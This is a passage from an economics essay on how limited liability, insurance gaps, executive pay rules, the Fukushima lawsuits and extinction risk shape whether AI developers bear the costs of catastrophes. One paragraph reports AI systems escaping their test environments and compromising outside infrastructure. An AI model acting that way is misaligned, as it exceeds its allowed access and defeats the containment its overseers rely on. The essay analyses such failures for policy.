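Victims can still get some of a company's future profits if it survives. Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer that filed for bankruptcy in 1982, set up a trust for the people its products had made ill, and the trust came to own most of the reorganized company. Victims of an AI disaster could receive shares in the same way. The shares would be worth a lot only if customers and researchers stayed and the government let the company keep operating, all of which is least likely after the worst disasters.

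### Harms of known size

The US National Hurricane Center estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage in 2005. Anthropic's cash in September 2026 would just have covered that amount, if nobody else had a claim on it. With the money from the listing, it could pay almost twice as much.

Anthropic could not come close to paying for a pandemic. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimates that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. About half of that is lost output, and the rest is a money value for early deaths, lasting illness and damage to mental health. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Anthropic's $237 billion is 1.5% of the $16 trillion estimate, and its entire market value in early December was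 about a tenth of that estimate.

A court would probably award far less than the full $16 trillion. American courts usually refuse compensation for financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage, so a restaurant that lost its customers in a lockdown would often get nothing. The company could pay a larger share of a smaller award, but other people would still bear much of the harm.

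### What the growth in wealth changes

Developers' new wealth weakens the argument about horizons. In 2023, a $20 billion judgment would have exceeded the value of everything Anthropic owned. By 2026 the company could pay that amount from cash. If one of its models enabled a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage, and courts held Anthropic responsible for all of it, the owners would bear the whole loss. The cap on their losses would therefore not matter, and a longer horizon would help price the harm.

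The same is true of Alphabet or Microsoft for even larger harms, provided that the parent company itself has to pay. If an AI laboratory is a department of its parent, victims can claim against everything the parent owns. If it is a separate subsidiary, limited liability protects the parent as it would any other shareholder. To recover from the parent, victims would have to show that it took part in the wrongdoing or abused the subsidiary's separate status. A rich parent might pay anyway to protect its reputation.

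*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that inability to pay is not the main thing distorting developers' choices. It argues that Shavell's model is too simple, partly because it leaves out franchise value. It also suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because both are racing for a market they consider enormously valuable.

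That is a good reason to doubt that a modest reserve would make these companies careful, but it doesn't show that they take trillions of dollars in harm into account. A company that can pay $20 billion passes the test, yet its owners still escape nearly all the cost of a pandemic.

### The insurance gap

Insurance could pay victims more than the company has. But a company that cannot pay for the whole harm has less reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought $100,000 of coverage, 70 percent of his premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay.

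The largest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities, but nobody sells it on that scale, says George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Shavell's model predicts roughly this demand from a company with a lot to lose. A policy for a few billion dollars protects money that the owners would otherwise have to pay, but a policy for trillions would mostly protect other people, so the owners would have little reason to buy it even if it existed.

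Insurers currently offer much less than the $20 billion in the solvency test. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, so reaching that amount would take 400 such policies. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's existing insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion settlement in an ordinary copyright dispute. Anthropic also discloses in its prospectus uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

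In a passage quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic warns that a catastrophe may be too large for even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which would cover about 7% of a $16 trillion disaster. That money also has to back their policies for storms, fires and car accidents.

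Ordinary business policies may cover some AI losses because they were written without AI in mind. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. In 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers including AIG and Chubb can now use. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

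That number counts filings, not customers who have lost cover. Bloomberg Law says the exclusions have seen limited use so far and that policyholders should worry more about older, broadly worded ones. Some brokers are also resisting the AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest of them, has said it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. But the disasters most relevant here were already largely uninsured, because standard policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

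The lack of insurance has one advantage for safety, which is that the company's own money remains at risk. An insured company may become careless if its insurer cannot see what precautions it takes, but if the insurer can see them, it can charge careful companies less. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance can therefore either strengthen or weaken the incentive to be safe.

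### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Two studies have measured how companies behave when the law changes how much of the damage they can avoid paying for. Both examine real companies handling dangerous materials, though neither concerns AI or a catastrophe.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas producers in Texas. Producers must plug wells that run dry because open wells can contaminate groundwater. Many small producers could avoid the cost by going bankrupt, leaving the state to pay. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, a guarantee that a bank or insurer would pay for the cleanup if the producer did not. The guarantor charged a fee and could refuse producers it considered too risky. The requirement took effect for each producer at its annual licence renewal, so Boomhower could compare producers already subject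 to it with those that were not yet.

According to a working-paper version of the study, about 5% of producers left the industry immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes improved sharply. The published version adds that larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

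These results fit Shavell's model closely. The bond changed the behaviour of companies that could otherwise have escaped the cost, but made little difference to those rich enough to have to pay anyway. The results also support the claim that the largest AI developers have strong reasons to avoid harms they can pay for. They are difficult to apply to AI catastrophes, though, because even the largest developer's assets are small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

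The Texas study leaves some doubt about whether short-sightedness played a role. Producers may not have to pay to plug a well for decades, so they could have neglected the cost because they were short-sighted as well as because they expected to escape it. The bond addressed both problems by making them pay a fee every year.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, avoid most of this difficulty. They studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 US Supreme Court decision about who pays to clean up industrial pollution. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts had fairly readily held parent companies responsible for a subsidiary's pollution, while others had protected them. The Supreme Court applied a single rule that protected parents unless they had helped run the polluting plant themselves or abused the subsidiary's separate status. Parents in some parts of the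 country therefore gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from the two groups' plants before and after the decision. Emissions rose 5% to 9% more at the plants whose parent companies had gained protection. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in equipment that reduces pollution, rather than from higher production. The incentive to pollute also appeared stronger at subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model would predict.

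The 5% to 9% increase is modest, which suggests that environmental regulation and other pressures still limited most pollution. The court's decision changed only who would have to pay. It gave nobody a reason to become less patient, yet the companies that expected to pay less spent less on preventing harm.

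## What can be taken from executives

Executives, not shareholders, decide when a model is ready for release. Boards and regulators can tie executives' pay to the outcomes of these decisions in several ways, which differ in what triggers a loss, how many years the pay stays at risk and how much can be taken.

### Vesting and holding periods

Under slow vesting, an executive who resigns or loses her job usually forfeits the shares that have not yet vested. She also loses money if the share price falls while she waits. Nobody has to prove that she did anything wrong, but she keeps the shares that have already vested.

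Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received 1,717,000 restricted stock units (promises of shares) in June 2025. One-twelfth was due to vest in February 2026, with the rest following quarterly, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the listing price of $83, the whole grant is worth about $143 million. The shares that vested for him during 2025 would be worth $420 million at that price, and he can no longer forfeit them under a vesting schedule. Dismissal is also a weak threat against the founders, who together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

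A holding requirement makes an executive keep her shares after they vest, and sometimes after she leaves. Many large British companies make departing directors hold a set amount of shares for two years. This stops an executive from releasing a risky product, selling her shares and resigning before the trouble starts. She loses money only if the share price falls, and the most she can lose is what the shares were worth. Unless the company forbids hedging, she can avoid even that loss, for instance by buying options that pay out when the price falls.

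Both devices are spreading in the United States, where the standard award depends on three years of results. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, now gives companies credit for vesting that lasts five years or more, according to A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026). It also accepts four years of vesting plus one of holding, or three plus two. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund has long argued for this kind of pay, partly because executives with performance targets may leave when they expect to miss them. These rules make an executive more like a patient shareholder, but they give her no more financial reason than that shareholder has to count the harm to anyone else.

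### Deferred bonuses

Britain has some of the most detailed rules on deferred bonuses, though they apply to banks and large investment firms, not to AI companies. Until October 2025, the best-paid senior managers had to wait up to seven years for part of their bonus, then another six to twelve months before they could sell any shares it included, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The minimum wait is now four years for everyone the rules cover. The bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that, according to *PS21/25* (2025) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the country's bank regulator.

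The bank therefore holds back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. It can release a quarter of this each year, so after two years there may be only £234,000 that it can still easily withhold.

A bank can cut a deferred bonus because of misconduct or a failure of risk management, even if its accounts were accurate. It must also consider cutting the pay of more senior managers, and the regulator expects it to freeze payments to anyone under investigation. A similar rule for AI companies could cover harm to outsiders if it treated a dangerous release as a failure of risk management.

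The PRA chose four years partly because of its own data. In recent years, about 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. The rest emerged after the last instalment was due. For these, the PRA relies partly on clawbacks, which last longer. It introduced a seven-year clawback for bank bonuses in 2015 and later let banks extend it to ten years for senior managers under investigation.

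### Pay in company debt

A board could also pay executives partly in the company's own bonds. Many American companies already do something close to this, because the pensions and deferred pay they owe executives usually rank as unsecured debts in bankruptcy. A bond pays a fixed amount however well the company does, so an executive who holds one gains little from a gamble that might double the share price. She loses money if the company defaults, whoever was to blame, and she bears that risk until the bond falls due.

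Holding debt also partly corrects the indifference that limited liability creates toward damage beyond the point of ruin. Suppose a company has $200 billion in assets and $100 billion in bonds that rank equally with victims' claims. If it causes $300 billion of damage, bondholders recover 50 cents on the dollar. If it causes $3 trillion, they recover about 6 cents. An executive with $20 million in bonds would lose $10 million in the first disaster and nearly $19 million in the second, while shareholders would lose everything in both. She therefore has some reason to care how bad a ruinous disaster is, but she has little left to lose on her bonds once the damage reaches a few trillion dollars.

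The board would have to choose the mix carefully. An executive paid mainly in debt might refuse useful risks as well as reckless ones, and shareholders have little reason to want that.

### Clawbacks

The American clawback rule is narrow, although clawbacks sound like the strongest of these devices. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) set out Rule 10D-1, which requires listed companies to recover pay only when they have to correct their published accounts.

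Under the SEC's clawback rule, a chief executive who received a $5 million bonus based on a year's profit must return $2 million if the corrected profit would have earned her $3 million. The rule covers the three financial years before the correction became necessary, and it applies to current and former executives whether or not they were at fault. HSF Kramer's *The SEC Adopts Incentive-Based Compensation Clawback Rule* (2022) explains that an older law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, required misconduct. Cooley PubCo's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the SEC accepting that officers who played no direct part in an error may have to pay.

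An AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon does not make last year's accounts wrong, so the rule would recover nothing. It might recover little even if the accounts were wrong. The rule may not cover salary, bonuses that depend only on operational targets, or shares that vest only with time, according to Mondaq's *Time to Dig In*. Amodei's salary and share awards, as Financial Express describes them, fall into these categories.

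Companies can write broader clawbacks into their contracts. Wells Fargo's board took about $69 million in forfeited shares and returned pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The case shows that a company can punish an executive for harm to outsiders, and it gives a sense of the sums involved.

### Personal wealth, indemnities and insurance

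A court can order an executive to pay damages that exceed her company compensation, but it cannot collect more than she owns. A founder with $10 billion could pay 0.06% of the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

She will often pay far less than she owns. Companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal costs and, where the law allows, the damages they owe. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company may pay damages that an executive owes to outsiders if she acted in good faith. It may not do so when shareholders sue her on the company's behalf, in what lawyers call a derivative suit, but directors' and officers' insurance can cover those damages instead. A Delaware company can also free its directors in advance from paying damages for ordinary carelessness. (The SEC's clawback rule is stricter. It forbids companies to reimburse executives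 for what they return or to pay for insurance against it.)

Boards that failed to demand adequate AI governance can expect derivative suits, according to National Law Review. Insurers may not always pay. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives cover over a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls. That would put more of executives' own money at risk, but also give them a reason to discourage such reports.

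### Deterring a harm without covering it

A penalty can prevent an act even when it is much smaller than the harm the act might do. A driver who could save ten minutes by parking across the exit of a fire station will not do it if she expects a $200 fine and the ten minutes are worth less than that to her. The fine deters her even though it would not pay for a house that burned down while the fire engine was stuck.

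This is the best reply to the point about personal wealth, and it works well when failures are likely to come to light. An executive might gain a $2 million bonus by skipping a required safety test. If she has a 50% chance of being caught and forfeiting $5 million in deferred pay, her expected loss is $2.5 million, which is more than the bonus, so she will run the test. The $5 million penalty is enough even if skipping the test would expose the public to $1 billion of harm.

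Now take an executive with a $10 billion stake in her company. A risky release would raise its value by 20%, or $2 billion, but has a 1% chance of wiping it out. Her expected loss is $100 million, about a twentieth of her expected gain, so she goes ahead. If c is the chance that she has to pay, the penalty must be larger than the gain multiplied by (1 − c)/c:

| Chance of having to pay | Penalty needed to outweigh a $2 billion gain |
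|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $18 billion |
| 1% | $198 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion |

The executive's $10 billion is enough only if the chance that she has to pay it is above 16.7%. A longer horizon does not help if it raises the value of the gain and the loss alike. Indemnities and insurance make the problem worse by lowering what she pays.

The reply has some force even when the chance of losing everything is 1%. The same executive would refuse to take that chance for a gain of less than about 1% of her stake, or $100 million. If releasing a model a month early would earn her only $10 million, she would have good reason to wait. A large stake can therefore deter an executive from taking such risks for small gains, but the possible gains in a race to build the most capable AI may be very large.

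The fine also works because everyone already knows that nobody should park there. But releasing a new model may do a great deal of good, and a penalty that stopped every release would stop the useful ones too. If regulators cannot say in advance which releases are too dangerous, they want the executive to weigh the harm herself, so her penalty has to reflect the size of the harm.

### Risk aversion

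These calculations treat a $10 billion loss as only five times as bad as a $2 billion gain is good. For most people the loss would be much worse than that, because it could ruin them, while the gain would barely change their lives. The next table shows the highest risk of losing her stake that the executive would accept for a 20% rise in its value. That risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her and on how much she owns outside the company.

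| Value of an extra dollar if she were twice as rich | With $100 million elsewhere | With $1 billion elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Half as much | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| A quarter as much | 0.17% | 1.5% |

A cautious executive would refuse the 1% gamble if she had only $100 million outside the company, but would accept it if she had $1 billion, because losing her stake would still leave her a billionaire. Holding requirements can therefore lengthen her horizon and, by keeping her fortune in the company, also make her more afraid of losing it.

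How much risk aversion helps depends on the executive. Founders of AI companies have already taken large risks with their careers, and some may care more about being first than about making more money. Risk aversion also applies only to an executive's own loss, however many people the disaster would kill.

### The Fukushima executives

The largest attempt to make executives pay for a disaster followed the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit for the damage, whether or not it had been careless, but required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover for the site.

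TEPCO could not pay the compensation it owed, so the state set up a public body to supply the money. In 2012 the state took majority control of the company for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO's shareholders kept their shares, which lost about nine-tenths of their value within three months of the accident. In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover the compensation money in the 2050 financial year at the earliest, and 15 years later if the share price stayed where it was, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

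Unlimited liability left TEPCO paying compensation for years with public money that it is supposed to return, but it did not make the company able to pay an unlimited amount. It is impossible to tell from one case whether the liability made TEPCO more careful before the accident.

In 2012 more than 40 shareholders sued five former TEPCO executives for ¥22 trillion, as IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* recounts. This was a derivative suit, so any money would have gone to the company, not the shareholders. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay ¥13.32 trillion, then about $97 billion. The presiding judge found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami, according to Fortune (2022). The award was thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil case, AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages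 verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) reports.

The four executives could never have paid the full amount. If each had owned $10 million (an invented figure), together they could have covered 0.04% of it. But if they had expected a court to take their savings, that threat might have been enough to make them act, since no executive stood to gain billions by postponing a sea wall.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. The main dispute was over a 2002 government earthquake assessment, which implied that a tsunami of about 15 metres could strike the plant. The High Court held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that this reasoning would mean nobody could ever be liable for neglecting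 safety, because earthquakes and tsunamis cannot yet be predicted. The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. A March 2026 review of the disaster's aftermath, *東日本大震災から15年* (2026), lists the High Court's decision as the latest ruling in the case.

Prosecutors also sought prison, a penalty that does not depend on how much someone owns. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that two of the former executives, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, were not guilty of causing deaths through negligence, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a Japanese anti-nuclear group. The case against a third, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had ended when he died in October 2024.

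Fukushima suggests that the rarity of disasters weakens deterrence in two ways. A disaster is unlikely to happen while a particular executive is in charge, and if one does, she can more easily argue that she could not have foreseen it. An AI executive might find that argument harder to make. Anthropic warns of a catastrophe in its own prospectus, and a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly quote that warning in court. The company would still have a defence if the warning was general and the disaster happened in a way nobody had described.

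### Pay tied to safety results

A board can cut an executive's pay before a catastrophe happens if it ties bonuses to safety work that it can check every year. Few companies that use AI in executive incentives seem to do this. For *AI in Incentive Plans* (2026), the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026, in which American companies report executive pay. Only 58 of the companies took AI into account, mostly to encourage its adoption, improve efficiency or raise business results. One industrial company replaced a measure of environmental and social performance with a measure of how widely its staff used AI.

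Microsoft is the clearest example of a large AI company that pays its leaders partly for security. After hackers breached its systems, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus. Security here means protecting Microsoft's products and customers from hackers, not addressing the wider dangers of AI. The sums are small relative to total pay. Chief executive Satya Nadella's whole cash bonus for 2025 was $9.56 million, about a tenth of the $96 million he received, according to *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*, and most of the rest was in shares.

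According to Financial Express, Anthropic's awards to Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, vest over time regardless of safety results. The public may soon learn less about such arrangements. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, proposed in November 2026, would focus pay disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer, which could leave out a president or a head of research.

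AI companies do have failures that a board could count. In the summer of 2026, systems from several leading developers escaped their test environments and compromised outside infrastructure, according to National Law Review. If a board cut every senior leader's bonus after such an escape, the penalty would be likely enough to matter, and no one would have to survive a catastrophe to collect it. The cuts would have to be large, because a leader with billions in shares would hardly notice losing a $1 million bonus. Someone other than the executives would also have to look for the escapes, since executives whose pay was at stake would have a reason not to find them.

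## Harms after which no one can collect

Victims of a pandemic or the loss of a power grid could still sue, and a richer company could pay them more. But if humanity went extinct, no victims, heirs or judges would be left, so no one could collect damages even if the company had set aside $100 trillion beforehand.

A permanent collapse might leave survivors, but they would have no courts to hear their claims and no markets where they could spend an award. Lawmakers can make a company pay only before such a collapse, for near misses, while courts still work.

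### Why investors cannot bet on extinction

Investors can bet on an ordinary disaster because some investments keep their value when others lose it. Someone who expects a hurricane to ruin an insurance company can bet against its shares or move her savings into government bonds. Buyers of catastrophe bonds lose their money if a particular disaster happens, so the extra interest they demand gives a rough idea of how likely they think it is.

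Extinction would make every investment worthless at once, which is why, as thezvi observed, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. Let p be the chance of extinction before some future date, and let V be what a security that pays out on that date would be worth today if extinction were impossible. The security is then worth

(1 − p) × V

A 10% chance of extinction cuts the value of $100 of Anthropic shares to $90. It does the same to $100 of Anthropic bonds, government bonds or shares in a soft drinks company. Because the risk lowers all of them in the same proportion, an investor who believes in it has no reason to swap one for another, and would hold the same portfolio if she thought the risk was zero.

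The share price of an AI company is therefore a poor warning of catastrophe. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%. Two months after the resignation, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. They could have fully believed the warning and still wanted the shares, if they expected large enough profits in the cases where humanity survived.

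Forecasting websites also cannot reward users for correctly predicting human extinction. Users of Metaculus, where people earn points for accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average in February 2025, with about 8 percentage points of that from AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025) report these figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* but caution that they are probably too optimistic, because "points won't matter if everybody dies".

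### What interest rates could reveal

An investor who fears extinction can still choose between saving her money and spending it now. If enough people feared it, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that beliefs about AI could therefore affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

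Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. By this they mean AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. In the simplest version of the theory,

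r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. The term ρ combines impatience with the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, g is 1% and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the interest rate rises to 31%.

Long-term rates were far below that level. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Halperin said in September 2025 that rates were still not particularly high (*What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Future of Life Institute Podcast).

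Low rates are better evidence against an expected boom than against a serious risk of extinction. By the formula, a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over the next 30 years raises ρ by only about 0.35 percentage points. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a rise that small. Interest rates would clearly reflect a fear of extinction only if investors thought extinction was very likely or very near.

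A rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret, because hope and fear about AI would both raise them. Competition for wealth could raise them too. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect to control AI labour in proportion to the wealth they hold when transformative AI arrives. They save to get a larger share, and lenders demand interest of 10% to 16% even though nobody in the model fears extinction.

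Other effects could keep interest rates low. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that rates might not rise with growth if that growth were very uncertain, if new products kept people eager to spend more, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by Maresca in which AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. Fear of extinction raises rates in every model that Chow and colleagues review, but an effect like Maresca's could cancel out that increase.

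Even a perfectly clear signal would not make AI companies pay for creating the risk. If fear of extinction raised interest rates by two points, a hospital borrowing to build a new wing would pay the same extra two points as an AI company.

Fear of extinction would also give owners a good reason to be less patient. The company worth $5 trillion to owners who discount at 3% is worth only about $3 trillion if they also expect a 2% chance of extinction every year. They would have less future profit to protect, and requiring them to hold their shares longer would not restore it.

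### Owners would die too

Extinction would kill a company's owners too, so they have reason to fear it even without the threat of a lawsuit or a falling share price. Matthew Barnett made this objection in June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. He was commenting on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), which introduced a guide for donors. The guide compared AI developers to chemical companies that profit while polluting other people's rivers.

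Barnett replied that developers would share an existential risk with everyone else, so he doubted that fully rational, fully informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously. He accepted that AI, like other technologies, has external costs, but thought the main problem was ignorance. The effects of widespread AI use over decades are hard to predict, so developers may act unwisely without meaning to impose costs on others.

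Owners cannot escape human extinction by selling their shares or declaring bankruptcy, and limited liability does not protect their lives. Even a selfish owner who believed the risk was real would therefore have a strong reason to reduce it.

An earlier post on the same forum, NickGabs's *Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* (2022), contains an answer to Barnett. It argues that a developer who built safe, highly capable AI would probably keep much of the economic gain, at least in the short term, but that if the AI were unsafe, nearly all of the harm would fall on the rest of the world and future generations. A commenter compares this to carbon emissions, much as Roe did with his car's exhaust. The commenter adds that a purely selfish person might accept a 10% chance of death for a 90% chance of enormous wealth and control over the future, while someone who counted everyone else's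 deaths would refuse.

How careful a selfish owner would be depends on how much she owns. Suppose a release would raise the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 20% if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. As in the earlier examples, an owner will accept a risk of up to G/(G + L), where G is her gain, but her loss L now includes the value she puts on her own life as well as her shares. US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. A billionaire would presumably pay far more to stay alive, so the table includes a founder who values her life at ten times her fortune:

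| Who decides | Gain | Loss in an extinction | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with $10,000 in shares, life valued at $10 million | $2,000 | $10 million | 0.02% |
| Founder with $10 billion in shares, life valued at $10 million | $2 billion | $10 billion | 16.7% |
| Founder with $10 billion in shares, life valued at $100 billion | $2 billion | $110 billion | 1.8% |
| All 340 million Americans, lives valued at $10 million each | $300 billion | $3,400 trillion | 0.009% |

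These figures are invented, except for the $10 million and the size of the population, and counting benefits to customers would raise the last figure. On these figures, Barnett seems right about ordinary shareholders. Someone with $10,000 in shares would be risking her life to gain only $2,000, so selfishness alone makes her almost as careful as the country as a whole. But the founder who values her life at $100 billion still accepts about 200 times as much risk as the country would, and founders usually make the decisions, as at Anthropic.

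Fear of death would also make a founder pay for some safety. Suppose every $7 billion the company spends halves a 1% risk of extinction. Her $10 billion stake is 0.67% of the company, so the first $7 billion costs her $47 million. If she values her life at $100 billion, halving the risk to her life and her stake is worth $550 million to her. She would approve the spending, and keep approving more until the risk fell to about 0.06%. If the company counted every American life, it would continue until the risk was about 0.0003%.

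### What a selfish population would spend

A whole population can be selfish and still spend a great deal on preventing extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates how much in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He compares AI risk to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

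In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of several years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as safety spending rises. She chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is her satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts the future. She spends until another dollar of consumption would be worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival that dollar could buy.

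Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- The risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and it comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year of the country's output, spent on safety, would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- People discount the future by about 1% a year.
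- Nobody cares about future generations.

On these assumptions, the population should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for ten years. The risk would fall to 0.67%.

Jones doesn't know most of these numbers, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, the removable share between nothing and all of it, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrives. He then repeated the exercise for a population with modest altruism, and for a selfish one facing a risk of up to 10%:

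| | Selfish | Modest altruism | Selfish, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, as a share of output | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In a third of the simulations, the selfish population spends nothing because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. At the baseline, the first dollar each person spends gives each of them about $3 worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would give them only 30 cents' worth, and they would be better off keeping it.

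The average of 8.1% depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has good data on how much safety a trillion dollars would buy, and researchers might run out of useful things to do with the money. The claim that spending should be at least 1% is easier to defend, since about two-thirds of the selfish simulations support it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% at more than $310 billion a year and said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

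### Together and alone

Jones calculates what people would choose if they all paid together. In his formula, the risk depends on total spending, which is the number of people, N, times the amount each pays, x. If everyone pays a dollar, each person benefits from $340 million of safety spending, whereas someone who pays a dollar alone benefits only from that dollar.

At the baseline, if everyone spends a dollar, each person gets about $3 worth of safety. If one American spends $1 million by herself, she gets less than one cent's worth, and the rest of the roughly $3 million benefit goes to other people. Even if she were patient enough not to discount the ten-year wait at all, she would still get less than a cent. A founder who valued her life at $100 billion would get about $88 worth from the same spending.

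The owners of an AI company are better placed than this lone donor because they control the dangerous system and can share the cost of a safety measure. But together they still pay all of that cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares. Jones sees "huge externalities" in AI developers' actions and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research.

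Competition makes acting alone even less attractive. Jones told Gilson that AI developers face a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. As in Tan's model, slowing down alone would not remove the danger, and a developer may believe it is more careful than its rivals. Its owners' fear of death changes this reasoning only if slowing down would make them noticeably safer.

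Growiec and Prettner also find that society should spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction. Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI, but Growiec and Prettner allow for not building it. In their model, a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would often prefer not to build the technology if the risk could not be reduced to zero. That preference disappears only if greater wealth can keep adding to human satisfaction without limit, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

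Both papers assume that one decision-maker bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, so they show how much a society should want to spend rather than how much a company's owners would.

### Why self-interest can favour the gamble

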